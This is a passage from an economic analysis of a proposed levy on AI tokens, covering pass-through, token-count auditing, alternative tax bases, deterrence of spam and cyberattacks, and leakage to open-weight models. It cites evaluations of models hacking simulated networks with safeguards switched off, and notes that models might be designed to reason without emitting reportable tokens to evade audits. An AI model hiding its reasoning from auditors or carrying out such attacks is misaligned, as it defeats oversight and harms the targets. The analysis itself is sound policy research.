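When suppliers have plenty of spare chips, they can serve more or fewer tokens at nearly the same cost per token, so the elasticity of supply, ε_S, is large. If ε_S is 10 and the elasticity of demand is 0.78, pass-through is 10/10.78, or 93%. Users then pay about 9% more and buy about 7% fewer tokens.

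Suppose the industry's chips can produce at most 100 trillion tokens a week. Suppliers charge $1 per million tokens because customers want exactly 100 trillion at that price. If suppliers add a 10% levy on top, customers want only 93 trillion, and some chips sit idle and earn nothing. Suppliers therefore cut their pre-levy price to 91 cents, so customers again pay $1 and buy 100 trillion tokens. Suppliers bear the whole levy, and they keep running the chips as long as 91 cents covers electricity and other running costs.

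The table shows the effect of a 10% levy at Lisk's two elasticities, 0.78 for a single seller and 0.11 for the whole market.

| Elasticity of supply | Price rise for users (demand 0.78) | Fall in use | Price rise for users (demand 0.11) | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed capacity) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 (ample capacity) | 9% | 7% | 10% | 1% |

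Use falls substantially only when both sides can respond. If users barely respond to price, they pay most of the levy and carry on.

In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez argue for a token tax and call for researchers to model pass-through, because higher prices could squeeze out people who can only just afford AI. They also want estimates of deadweight loss, which is the value of the use that a tax prevents, minus the cost of supplying it. With ample capacity and an elasticity of 0.78, a 10% levy cuts use by about 7%, and the deadweight loss is about half the product of those two figures, or 0.35% of spending on tokens. The levy raises about 9% of spending, so each dollar of revenue costs about four cents in lost value. With fixed capacity, the levy doesn't reduce total use, so it raises money without any deadweight loss but does nothing to reduce harm.

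### Whether capacity was fixed in late 2026

Computing capacity was in very short supply in late 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors it was "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, 2026). Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and charged 20% more when it renewed expiring contracts. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (凤凰网, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). S&P Global had already described the same problem at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in March (*Hyperscaler earnings quarterly*, 2026).

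Companies that rent out chips have an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but Oracle's customers did pay the extra 20%. New capacity also arrives slowly. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, describes data center projects delayed by slow permitting and shortages of equipment and labor.

But the number of tokens can change even when the number of chips is fixed. 凤凰网 reports that Microsoft's engineers freed up GPUs and other hardware through efficiency improvements and gave the capacity to Foundry, the company's platform for AI models. AI companies can also move chips between serving customers and training new models. A levy on inference alone would make training more attractive, so developing stronger models would replace some of the use the levy prevented. OpenAI also cut the price of a small model by 80% in July, which a supplier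 would have had little reason to do if it couldn't serve more tokens.

A 10% levy in late 2026 would therefore probably have reduced use in its first few months, but by less than the 7% in the ample-capacity case. The effect would grow over the following years. A levy that suppliers absorb lowers the return on new data centers, so companies build fewer, and prices end up higher than they would have been.

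During a shortage, a levy can also raise prices without reducing total use. Thoelcke quotes the television host Jim Cramer, who said CoreWeave's chief executive had described demand for 2027 as ten times what the company could supply. A supplier that is turning customers away can add the whole levy to its price and still sell everything, because waiting customers replace those who give up.

A fixed charge per token could reduce the number of tokens produced even if every chip stayed busy. Suppose a chip can produce 10 million tokens an hour with a small model or one million with a large one. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would cost the supplier $5 an hour with the small model and 50 cents with the large one. Suppliers would therefore move some chips to large models, and customers would have less reason to choose small ones. A levy set as a percentage of the price would have neither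 effect.

### Market power and selling below cost

The pass-through formula assumes that many suppliers compete and none can set the market price, but only a few companies sell the strongest models. When a supplier has market power, pass-through depends on how quickly it loses customers as its price rises.

Zhang and colleagues consider 73% of the price a typical margin, which leaves 27% for costs. A supplier that always kept this margin would raise its price by $3.70 ($1/0.27) for every dollar a levy added to its costs. Mark Cuban's proposed levy of 50 cents per million tokens would then raise the price of a million tokens by $1.85. A 10% levy would raise the price by 10%.

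If demand instead followed a straight line, each further price increase would drive away a larger percentage of the remaining customers. A single supplier facing that demand would pass on only half of a fixed charge, so Cuban's levy would add 25 cents to the price. A 10% levy would affect its pricing as much as a 10% rise in costs. Since costs are 27% of the price, that rise would equal 2.7% of the price, and the supplier would pass on half of it, about 1.4%, which users would barely notice. Demirer and colleagues assume a constant elasticity, so their results can't show which shape of demand is closer to the truth.

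A supplier that sells below cost to win customers might absorb a small levy for the same reason. PitchBook argues that private lenders are already covering such losses, and the lenders might cover slightly larger ones for a while. But every rival would owe the levy too, so companies in a price war might welcome it as a reason for all of them to raise prices at once.

### How Irwin, Wu and Barez would check the count

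Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of the customer's token bill and collect it in the country where the customer is billed. They would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, as well as sales to other businesses. The cloud company that runs the model would check the AI company's figures and report the tax due. It would try three kinds of audit, moving to the next when one failed.

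The cloud company starts with black-box verification, which means checking the token count without seeing inside the model. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. Irwin and colleagues would also require them to record token use, so that tax authorities could compare these logs with the AI company's report.

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to verify token counts when the AI company wants to deceive the auditor. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so "unhappy" might be one token or two. The AI company could report the lower count, omit hidden reasoning, or say it had run a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues propose research on watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that might reveal which model wrote it and how many tokens it used. They don't know whether watermarks can guarantee a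 count or survive attempts to defeat them. The cloud company would also have little independence if, like Google, it ran its own models.

Most research on token audits concerns suppliers that overcharge customers, but a levy would give suppliers a reason to report too few tokens. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, conclude that no audit can guarantee the count if its evidence comes from the company being audited. One of the methods they studied raises an alarm only when reported counts are too high, so a supplier that under-reported every request would pass. A tax authority would need a test that also detects counts that are too low.

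*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising system called TokenProv. The user signs an authorization that limits tokens and spending. The agent program, the broker that routes each request and the model's supplier then sign records as they hand the request on. An auditor matches every request the supplier accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. To show that the token count is right, the supplier can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a record of what it ran. Or the supplier can commit to a sealed record and produce a mathematical proof if the auditor asks for one.

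With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed across five models and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. It rejected all 1,600 dishonest bills in the tests. But its guarantee covers only requests that left a signed record the auditor can see. Unlike a customer who suspects overcharging, one who shares in the savings from an untaxed sale has no reason to produce a missing record. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that verification creates overhead that consumer services needing fast answers may not accept.

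Ordinary invoices would provide much of the verification needed for a percentage tax on token bills. A supplier that billed customers for 100 million tokens and reported 60 million would leave evidence in its customers' accounts. Technical verification matters more for a fixed charge per token, and for subscriptions, where no bill shows how many tokens the customer used.

If the cloud company couldn't verify the token count, it would charge a norm rate, based on a typical number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which taxes oil at an official "norm price" instead of the price companies report. An independent commission would publish and regularly update the average number of tokens for each type of model and language. A supplier whose reported use fell below a set threshold would pay the norm rate.

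Someone still has to verify which model ran, since a dishonest supplier would name the one with the lowest norm. No one has worked out how to calculate the norms or how often to change them. Honest suppliers could also lose out, because a black-box auditor might mistake a new model's shorter answers for under-reporting. GPT-5.5, for example, answered long prompts more briefly than GPT-5.4 did.

Norms have a worse flaw as a safety measure, because a tax based on average use doesn't charge for each extra token. The 400-step agent run described earlier uses fourteen times as many tokens as the 100-step run. With a norm for each call to the model, it would owe only four times as much tax. With a norm for each run, both would owe the same, and the customer would have no tax reason to stop an agent that was stuck.

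In a **white-box audit**, the law would require the AI company to show outside auditors how it generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a last resort, because companies would object to exposing their intellectual property. But they concede that a token tax introduced now would need white-box audits, since the other two methods remain unsolved. Their claim that governments can already enforce a token tax therefore depends on the kind of audit they consider hardest to put into law.

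Even with access, auditors can't verify the token count unless they establish that the records are complete and that the program they inspect is the one customers use. If a model's weights are public, an auditor can rerun a request and compare the answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tries to provide a similar check for secret models using verifiable computation, in which a supplier proves that it ran a particular program without revealing the model. Irwin and colleagues list confidentiality, speed and scale as open problems for such methods.

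### Ways to shrink the count

A supplier could also reduce its tax without falsifying any records, by changing what counts as a token or how it sells the model. Taxes on value, computation or electricity would each prevent some of this.

| How the supplier reduces the count | Tax on value | Tax on computation | Tax on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each token longer | No saving if the price per token rises to match | Saving only if the model does less work | Saving only if the model uses less power |
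| Leaves out hidden reasoning | No saving if the customer pays the same | No saving | No saving |
| Bundles AI into another product | Government must estimate AI's share of the price | No saving | No saving |
| Uses the model internally | Government must estimate a price | No saving | No saving |

Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about longer tokens, because they think more efficient tokenization would save energy. They are more concerned that a uniform charge per token would tax speakers of some languages more heavily for the same service, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. They would set separate rates for different languages and families of models.

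A supplier could save much more on the levy by leaving out hidden reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's sample call, reporting only the visible text would cut the total, including input, from 1,261 tokens to 237. A law could require suppliers to report hidden tokens, but suppliers might then design models that do more of their reasoning without writing tokens.

Bundling is the main weakness of a tax on value. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription by $5, it could attribute most of the increase to other features, even if the assistant accounts for all of it. It could also keep the price unchanged and claim that the AI was free.

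A tax at the point of sale would miss a company's internal use of its own models, including powerful ones it hasn't released. H.R. 10044 might cover such use, depending on its wording. PRIA describes a tax on the value of tokens that companies process, while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes one on the tokens they sell. Models that businesses download and host themselves raise a similar problem, which Irwin and colleagues would address by monitoring advanced chips.

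### Computation or electricity as the tax base

A tax on computation would charge for each floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic calculation on a chip. Irwin and colleagues treat it as one of the most serious alternatives to a token tax and accept that it may be easier to audit. The EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden have already used computation as a rough measure of risk, setting thresholds based on the amount used to train a model.

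They reply that computation is a poor measure of the work AI takes over from people. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer later halves the computation this takes. The website is worth as much as before, but the FLOP tax falls by half while a token tax stays the same. They also say that a token tax makes it easier to set different rates for different models. They are open to combining the two taxes.

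The website argument also applies to harm, since a scam message does just as much damage after an efficiency gain. But a FLOP tax, unlike a uniform token charge, would fall more heavily on large models, which are often more capable, than on the small models that are good enough for spam. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so one that uses ten times as many parameters would owe ten times as much per token.

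Companies could avoid a FLOP tax too, for example by using less precise numbers, so the law would have to say whether a 4-bit calculation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The tax would also bear little relation to the cost of using a chip. A chip does far more arithmetic per hour when reading prompts than when writing answers, so the tax on an hour of reading might be about three times the tax on an hour of writing.

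Electricity is easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. But Faivre and Cen explain that it is hard to decide which electricity was used for AI. They give the example of a search engine whose results generate data that a company later uses to train a model. A tax on all of a data center's electricity avoids this problem but also charges for video streaming and email. It also taxes training and inference alike, and companies might move their computing abroad in response.

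The electricity tax that Leddy describes, one cent per kilowatt-hour under H.R. 10102, would hardly affect the price of tokens. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $3 an hour, the tax comes to 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.5% of the rent. The tax would have to be 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise the rent by 10%, and that is more than American industrial customers typically pay for the electricity itself.

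### Innovation, retaliation and administrative cost

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that high taxes reduce patenting and drive innovative firms to other countries. They would limit the damage by exempting small companies and introducing the tax gradually. They also cite Korinek and Lockwood's argument that a tax on consumption, unlike one on capital, doesn't discourage investment. That argument works only if consumers bear the tax. With capacity as tight as it was in late 2026, suppliers might bear much of it at first, which would reduce the return on the data centers they had built.

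Another objection is that the United States and China could block a token tax in smaller countries. When European governments taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, and they point out that the EU adopted its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition.

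They also expect the commission, audits and regular updates to norm rates to be expensive, but think the expense would be small compared with the tax revenue governments could lose as AI replaces workers. A government that wanted the levy for safety would instead have to weigh the cost of enforcement against the harm the levy prevented. If suppliers absorbed most of the levy, it would prevent very little harm, and the government would still have to pay for the audits.

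## Whether a levy on all tokens reduces the harmful uses

Even if suppliers pass on the whole levy and the government counts every token, harm won't fall unless the people causing it cut back. Since everyone pays the same rate, the result depends on how sensitive harmful users are to price compared with everyone else.

### The best single rate

Economists met this problem long before AI, in deciding what to charge for crowded roads. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked how to set one charge for everybody when some users do far more harm to others than the rest. The best charge is an average of the harm per unit, in which each group counts according to how much it cuts back when the price rises:

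*t* = Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ.

Here *h*ᵢ is the harm that each unit bought by group *i* does to other people, and *s*ᵢ is the number of units the group gives up when the price rises slightly.

Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, derives the formula by finding when a further small increase in the charge stops being worthwhile. The people who give up a unit valued it at its cost plus the charge, so society loses *t* on each unit given up but avoids *h*ᵢ of harm. The charge is right when the total loss, *t*Σ*s*ᵢ, equals the total gain, Σ*h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

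Suppose people buy 1,000 units of AI use at $1 each. Of these, 990 are harmless, with an elasticity of 1. The other 10 do $100 of harm each, and the people buying them have an elasticity of 0.2. A price rise of one cent then removes 9.9 harmless units but only 0.02 harmful ones, so the best levy is

*t* = ($100 × 0.02) / (9.9 + 0.02) = $0.20.

(Using the responses at the taxed price instead gives about 24 cents.) The table compares this levy with two others. The value lost is the deadweight loss from the use people give up.

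| Levy | Fall in harmless use | Fall in harmful use | Harm avoided | Value lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents on every unit | 17% | 4% | $36 | $16 | $20 |
| $1 on every unit | 50% | 13% | $130 | $190 | −$60 |
| $100 on harmful units only | 0% | 60% | $600 | $90 | $510 |

The 10 harmful units do $1,000 of damage, which averages $1 over all 1,000 units. A government that set the levy at that average, without considering who would cut back, would make things worse. If harmful users were as price-sensitive as everyone else, $1 would be the right rate and would halve both kinds of use. If they ignored the price, the best levy would be zero, however much damage they did.

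Even the best uniform levy achieves only about 4% of what a charge on the harmful units alone could. The example exaggerates the problem by design, but real uniform taxes also perform badly. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best uniform gasoline tax removed less than a third of the welfare loss from cars' air pollution. Gasoline is a favorable case because the owners of dirtier vehicles respond more strongly to fuel prices, as an earlier version of the paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, reports. With tokens, a much smaller share of use causes the harm, and the worst users may respond less to price.

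Diamond also found that the charge should be lower when the most harmful users care little about price but a lot about congestion. Struyven gives an example with two people, one who minds the price and one who minds the traffic. A toll keeps the first off the road, the lighter traffic brings the second onto it, and the best toll is zero even though each harms the other. AI services were congested in late 2026. If a levy drove away students and small firms, an attacker who had been waiting for capacity might get faster answers and looser usage limits.

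The formula is of little use for catastrophic harm. If each harmful unit in the example did $10,000 of damage instead of $100, the best levy would be about $7,000 a unit, which would effectively ban ordinary use. The formula also requires a dollar value for each harm. Faivre and Cen think that violations of people's rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poor candidates for taxation.

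### What harmful users stand to gain

A person who plans to harm others for profit will go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the tokens and everything else the plan needs. A levy therefore stops only the plans whose expected profit before the levy is less than the levy.

Mass low-value abuse is the harmful use most likely to be close enough to breaking even for a levy to stop it. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, collected some of the few real figures on the economics of spam. About 0.003% of messages led to a sale, or 30 sales per million. Writing a million individual messages with GPT-6 Luna costs $170, or $5.67 per sale, and a 10% levy would add 57 cents. A spammer who made $6 per sale before paying for tokens would have to stop. But one seller of fake medicine paid $2.50 for a product and charged $59.95. Thirty such sales earn about $1,720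 after paying for the product, so the token bill would have to rise tenfold to wipe out the profit, even if better-written messages didn't improve the response rate.

Spammers can also save on tokens by sending everyone the same text. In 2004 they often charged their clients about $50 per million messages, less than a third of what it would now cost to have Luna write a million individual ones. A steep levy might push some spammers back to identical messages, which spam filters could recognize more easily.

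Targeted attacks need far less volume, and each success may be worth far more. In April, Breunig (2026) estimated in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that one AI attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost $12,500, so a 10% levy would have added $1,250. But Crosley (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that the estimate charged every token at the output rate. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later priced runs of the same length on other models, they cost between $1.19 and $85. None of those runs completed the attack, so a successful one may cost more, and the model Breunig wrote about was five times as expensive per token as the one behind the $85 figure. Crosley guesses that an attempt with the more expensive model would cost a few hundred dollars.

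The most expensive well-documented effort is cryptography research on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that was designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack endangered no one, but the figure indicates what a serious effort costs. A 10% levy would have added about $10,000, which would be unlikely to deter a government or criminal group that expected to break a system in actual use.

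Such work also has costs beyond tokens. Anthropic spent about the same amount on a second attack, against a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and its researchers then needed several hundred hours to check the result and write it up. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would cost $30,000, three times the levy. A fixed charge per token would have added even less to the cost than a percentage. The AES work produced about a billion output tokens, so Mark Cuban's 50 cents per million would come to $500, or more if the charge also covered input.

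Falling prices soon outweigh a levy here too. Crosley reports that Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 per million tokens, while the later Mythos 5.1 costs $10 and $50. With the same number of tokens, the HAWK attack would now cost about $40,000. A 150% levy would be needed to bring it back to $100,000.

Accidents are different because nobody profits from them. The customers whose agents delete the wrong files are ordinary customers who probably respond to price much as others do. If a levy usefully reduces any kind of risky use, it is probably accidents and low-margin spam. Even so, a 10% levy would probably cut ordinary customers' metered use by less than 10%.

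### How much success the tokens buy

A levy might still weaken attackers it doesn't deter, since they could afford fewer tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points.

A 10% levy reduces the number of tokens an attacker can buy on a fixed budget by about 9%, or a seventh of a doubling (log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14). AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is an average gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, so the levy would lower a 30% success rate to about 29.3%. A 100% levy would lower it to 24.6%.

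An attacker who can choose the budget loses about the same amount. Let *G* be the gain from a successful attack and *b* the extra chance of success from each doubling. The most profitable budget is then

*bG* / ln 2,

which doesn't depend on the price of tokens. With a gain of $1,000 and *b* = 0.054, the attacker spends $78 with or without the levy, assuming the same pattern continues at that budget. The levy reduces the number of tokens by 9%, so the attacker's elasticity of demand is 1, as high as most estimates for honest customers. But the chance of success falls by only 0.7 points. Even a good estimate of how attackers' token use responds to price would therefore overstate the effect on harm.

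Some tasks have a minimum price. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the cyber tasks needed a budget of more than 10 million tokens, and no model completed a particular simulated network attack with less than 30 million. A levy could stop an attacker who could barely afford such a task. But the minimum falls as models improve. In another study, AISI gave successive models 10 million tokens each to attempt a 32-step network attack. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 models to 9.8 for the February 2026 models.

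The latest results make price look even less important. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the quickest run at about $50, to which a 10% levy would add $5. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real attack could cost considerably more, but the levy would reach $1,000 only if the attack cost $10,000, about 200 times as much as the quickest run.

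Safeguards had a much larger effect than any of these price changes. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models hacking exercises with a limit of about $2 per attempt. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91%. Most of the other models solved exercises at an average cost of $1 to $4 each, so a 10% levy would have added 10 to 40 cents. However, not every model refused, and refusals also block people with legitimate reasons to attempt the exercises.

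### The proposal to charge for email

People have tried before to stop abuse by making each message harder to send. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending an email, an approach now called proof of work. The best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, requires the sender to find a string of characters whose hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) begins with a certain number of zeros. Finding one takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it almost instantly. An ordinary person would barely notice a few seconds of computing, while a spammer sending millions of messages would not have enough computers.

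Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and assumed that a full-time spammer with 100 machines would want to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if sending became harder. At that price, a computer would bring in the required $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day, and each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold it to that number.

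Spammers could also steal computing time, because viruses had already given them control of huge numbers of other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam to no more than about 1% of email would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes per message.

Any puzzle hard enough to stop spam would also have stopped a lot of ordinary email. Laurie and Clayton checked both limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which was well below both limits, but some people sent far more. After allowing for spammers' faster machines, the limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending their normal daily mail. Many people also turned on their computers only shortly before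 sending, and hour by hour the scheme would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of customers.

Defenders of proof of work replied that the work required didn't have to be the same for every message. Back pointed out that a sender could be required to do the work only when first writing to someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that such schemes might change the calculation but added many complications, and that proof of work could not be a solution by itself. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed using spam filters to decide which messages should require work. Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed easier puzzles for senders with a good record. An article on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, explains that a computer sending email for the first time has a more than 95% chance of sending spam. The same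 article reports that Dwork agreed hijacked computers had made the original idea unusable.

All of these repairs make suspicious senders pay more than others, which a uniform token levy can't do. A token levy is also less well targeted, because spammers sent more email than nearly everyone else, whereas harmful users of AI may use fewer tokens than honest ones. A million scam messages of the kind described earlier take 500 million tokens, while the engineer who worked with Claude Code for ten weeks used 990 million. A levy of 10% of the bill would add $17 for the scammer on GPT-6 Luna and about $82 for the engineer at Fable 5.2's rates.

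A levy has one advantage over proof-of-work puzzles in that it wastes less. Everything an honest sender spends on a puzzle is wasted, because the electricity produces nothing of value. A levy moves money from the user to the government, which can spend it on something useful, so the only waste is the cost of collection and the deadweight loss.

### What defenders and safety testers would pay

People trying to prevent harm also buy tokens. Breunig argues that securing a system requires its owner to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. A levy raises both sides' costs by the same percentage, so at first it seems to give neither an advantage.

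A levy on all tokens could cost defenders more in total than an attacker, because every organization has to test its own systems while an attacker can choose one weak target. Crosley describes a test in which AISI used AI models to look for flaws in a copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route into the system for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. If 10,000 organizations each spent £1,000 on similar tests, a 10% levy would cost them £1 million between them. An attacker who spent £1,000 looking for the weakest of them would pay £100. AISI thinks larger token budgets could have turned up more flaws in its platform, so an organization that cut its testing to stay within budget might miss some.

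Other defensive work depends less on the number of tokens. Kassianik and colleagues also had models investigate records of past attacks. Doubling one model's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because choosing the right searches mattered more than making many. But in the hacking exercises, raising the same model's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its success rate from 76% to 86%. A levy might therefore hinder attackers slightly more than the people investigating them, though a 10% levy would have little effect on either.

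Safety testers need large token budgets for the same reason attackers do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests with small token budgets may miss abilities that appear only when a model can use more tokens. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can complete cyber tasks that would take a person up to about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, that limit rises to about 14 hours. A tester who used the smaller budget to save money could pass a dangerous model as safe.

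A 10% levy would add little to the cost of safety testing for now. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the levy would add $1 per run. Reliable results take many tasks and several attempts at each, but even 10,000 runs would add only $10,000 in levies. A levy high enough to trouble attackers would be a much bigger problem for testers. At 500%, it would add $500,000 to the cost of those 10,000 runs, unless the government exempted testers and could identify them. It would also have added $500,000 to the cost of the HAWK research, even though that work was defensive and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw before announcing it.

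### Taxing an input to production

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that taxing AI makes the whole economy less productive because businesses use it to make other things. Albrecht mainly criticizes taxes on chips and data centers, and regards a token tax that exempts sales between businesses as an ordinary sales tax. But the objection does apply to a safety levy, which would have to cover tokens bought by businesses.

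Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing what people consume rather than what businesses buy rests on a result in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971). Suppose a firm can translate a manual with $10 of tokens or with $10.50 of older software. A 10% levy raises the price of the tokens to $11, so the firm uses the older software. The translation now takes 50 cents more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished manual would have raised money without affecting which tool the firm used.

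The standard reply is that this result assumes the tokens harm nobody else. If the $10 of tokens also did $1 of damage to other people, their true cost would be $11, the older software really would be cheaper, and the levy would lead the firm to the right choice. Albrecht accepts this Pigouvian principle. Economists have studied how to combine the two aims. *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world* (Murty, 2018) extends Diamond and Mirrlees's framework to economies where production and consumption harm other people, and includes taxes on inputs.

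The reply works well for a factory where every ton of coal pollutes, but it is weaker for tokens, because nearly all the firms that switched to a worse method would prevent no harm by doing so. In the 1,000-unit example, the 20-cent levy wastes $16 to prevent $36 of damage, which is still worthwhile. The $1 levy is five times as large but wastes about twelve times as much.

Albrecht also doubts that computing does more harm than good to outsiders. Companies may learn from one another's work as the industry grows, and a technology used in every industry can lead to inventions whose value its producers never collect. If the benefits to outsiders are larger than the harm, the right policy is a subsidy instead of a levy. Albrecht doesn't recommend a subsidy, because nobody knows how large these benefits are. Albrecht is also wary of arguments that merely assert AI is wonderful or deadly.

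Under Diamond's formula, the best levy depends heavily on whether harmless use benefits outsiders. If each of the 990 harmless units brought outsiders a benefit of 20 cents, the best levy would fall from 20 cents to a fifth of a cent, even though the other 10 units would still do $100 of damage each.

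## Movement to open-weight models and untaxed suppliers

A levy will shift some use from taxed suppliers to untaxed ones, which economists call leakage. If the users who move are mostly students and small firms, the government loses revenue but harm hardly changes. The levy can increase harm if attackers also move, because the taxed suppliers' safeguards no longer apply to them.

### Ways to avoid a levy

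Users can avoid a levy by running an open-weight model on hardware they own or rent. A company that rents out chips charges by the hour and may not know how many tokens its customers generate. Buying tokens for the same model from a hosting company doesn't avoid the levy unless the law exempts open-weight models, because the host can count tokens as easily as OpenAI can.

Customers can also buy from foreign suppliers, which have little reason to pay the tax if they have no office in the taxing country. The government could instead collect it from intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which takes payment on behalf of many suppliers and already adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, according to Demirer and colleagues. Many developers evidently pay that fee to avoid opening an account with each supplier, so a levy of similar size may not make them switch to a foreign supplier.

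When someone uses stolen access, the victim of the theft pays the levy. A levy would also raise the legal price, which would let resellers of stolen tokens charge more.

### Quality and price of open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match Astra between March and June 2027. However, AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

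The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A 10% levy would add $1.25 per task to the cost of Opus 4.5, but switching to DeepSeek V4-Pro already saves $12.22 per task.

Open models are also cheaper for uses other than hacking. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of equal measured ability. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, found that the median list price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023.

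### The hardware they need

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, has 550 billion parameters. At 4 bits they take up 275 gigabytes, which would fit on four 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, four chips rent for $12 an hour, or $8,760 a month.

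A 10% levy would give few customers a reason to rent chips and run open-weight models themselves. Suppose a firm spends $8,000 a month on hosted tokens and could do the same work on four chips that rent for $8,760. The levy would raise its hosted bill to $8,800, so renting would save $40 a month, before the firm paid anyone to run the system. A firm that spends $7,000 a month would lose money by moving to the same four chips. Hosts also keep their chips busy by serving many customers at once, while most firms would leave theirs idle for much of the day.

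Small models need far less. Qwen4 35B A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it also runs quickly. Suppose the card generates 1,000 tokens a second by processing many messages at once, and the computer draws half a kilowatt. Generating the million scam messages described earlier, at 300 tokens each, would take about 83 hours and 42 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $6, compared with $170 for GPT-6 Luna before any levy. A per-token levy is better suited to mass spam than to other kinds of deliberate misuse, but mass spam is also the easiest kind to move to a home computer.

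### Shares of tokens and spending

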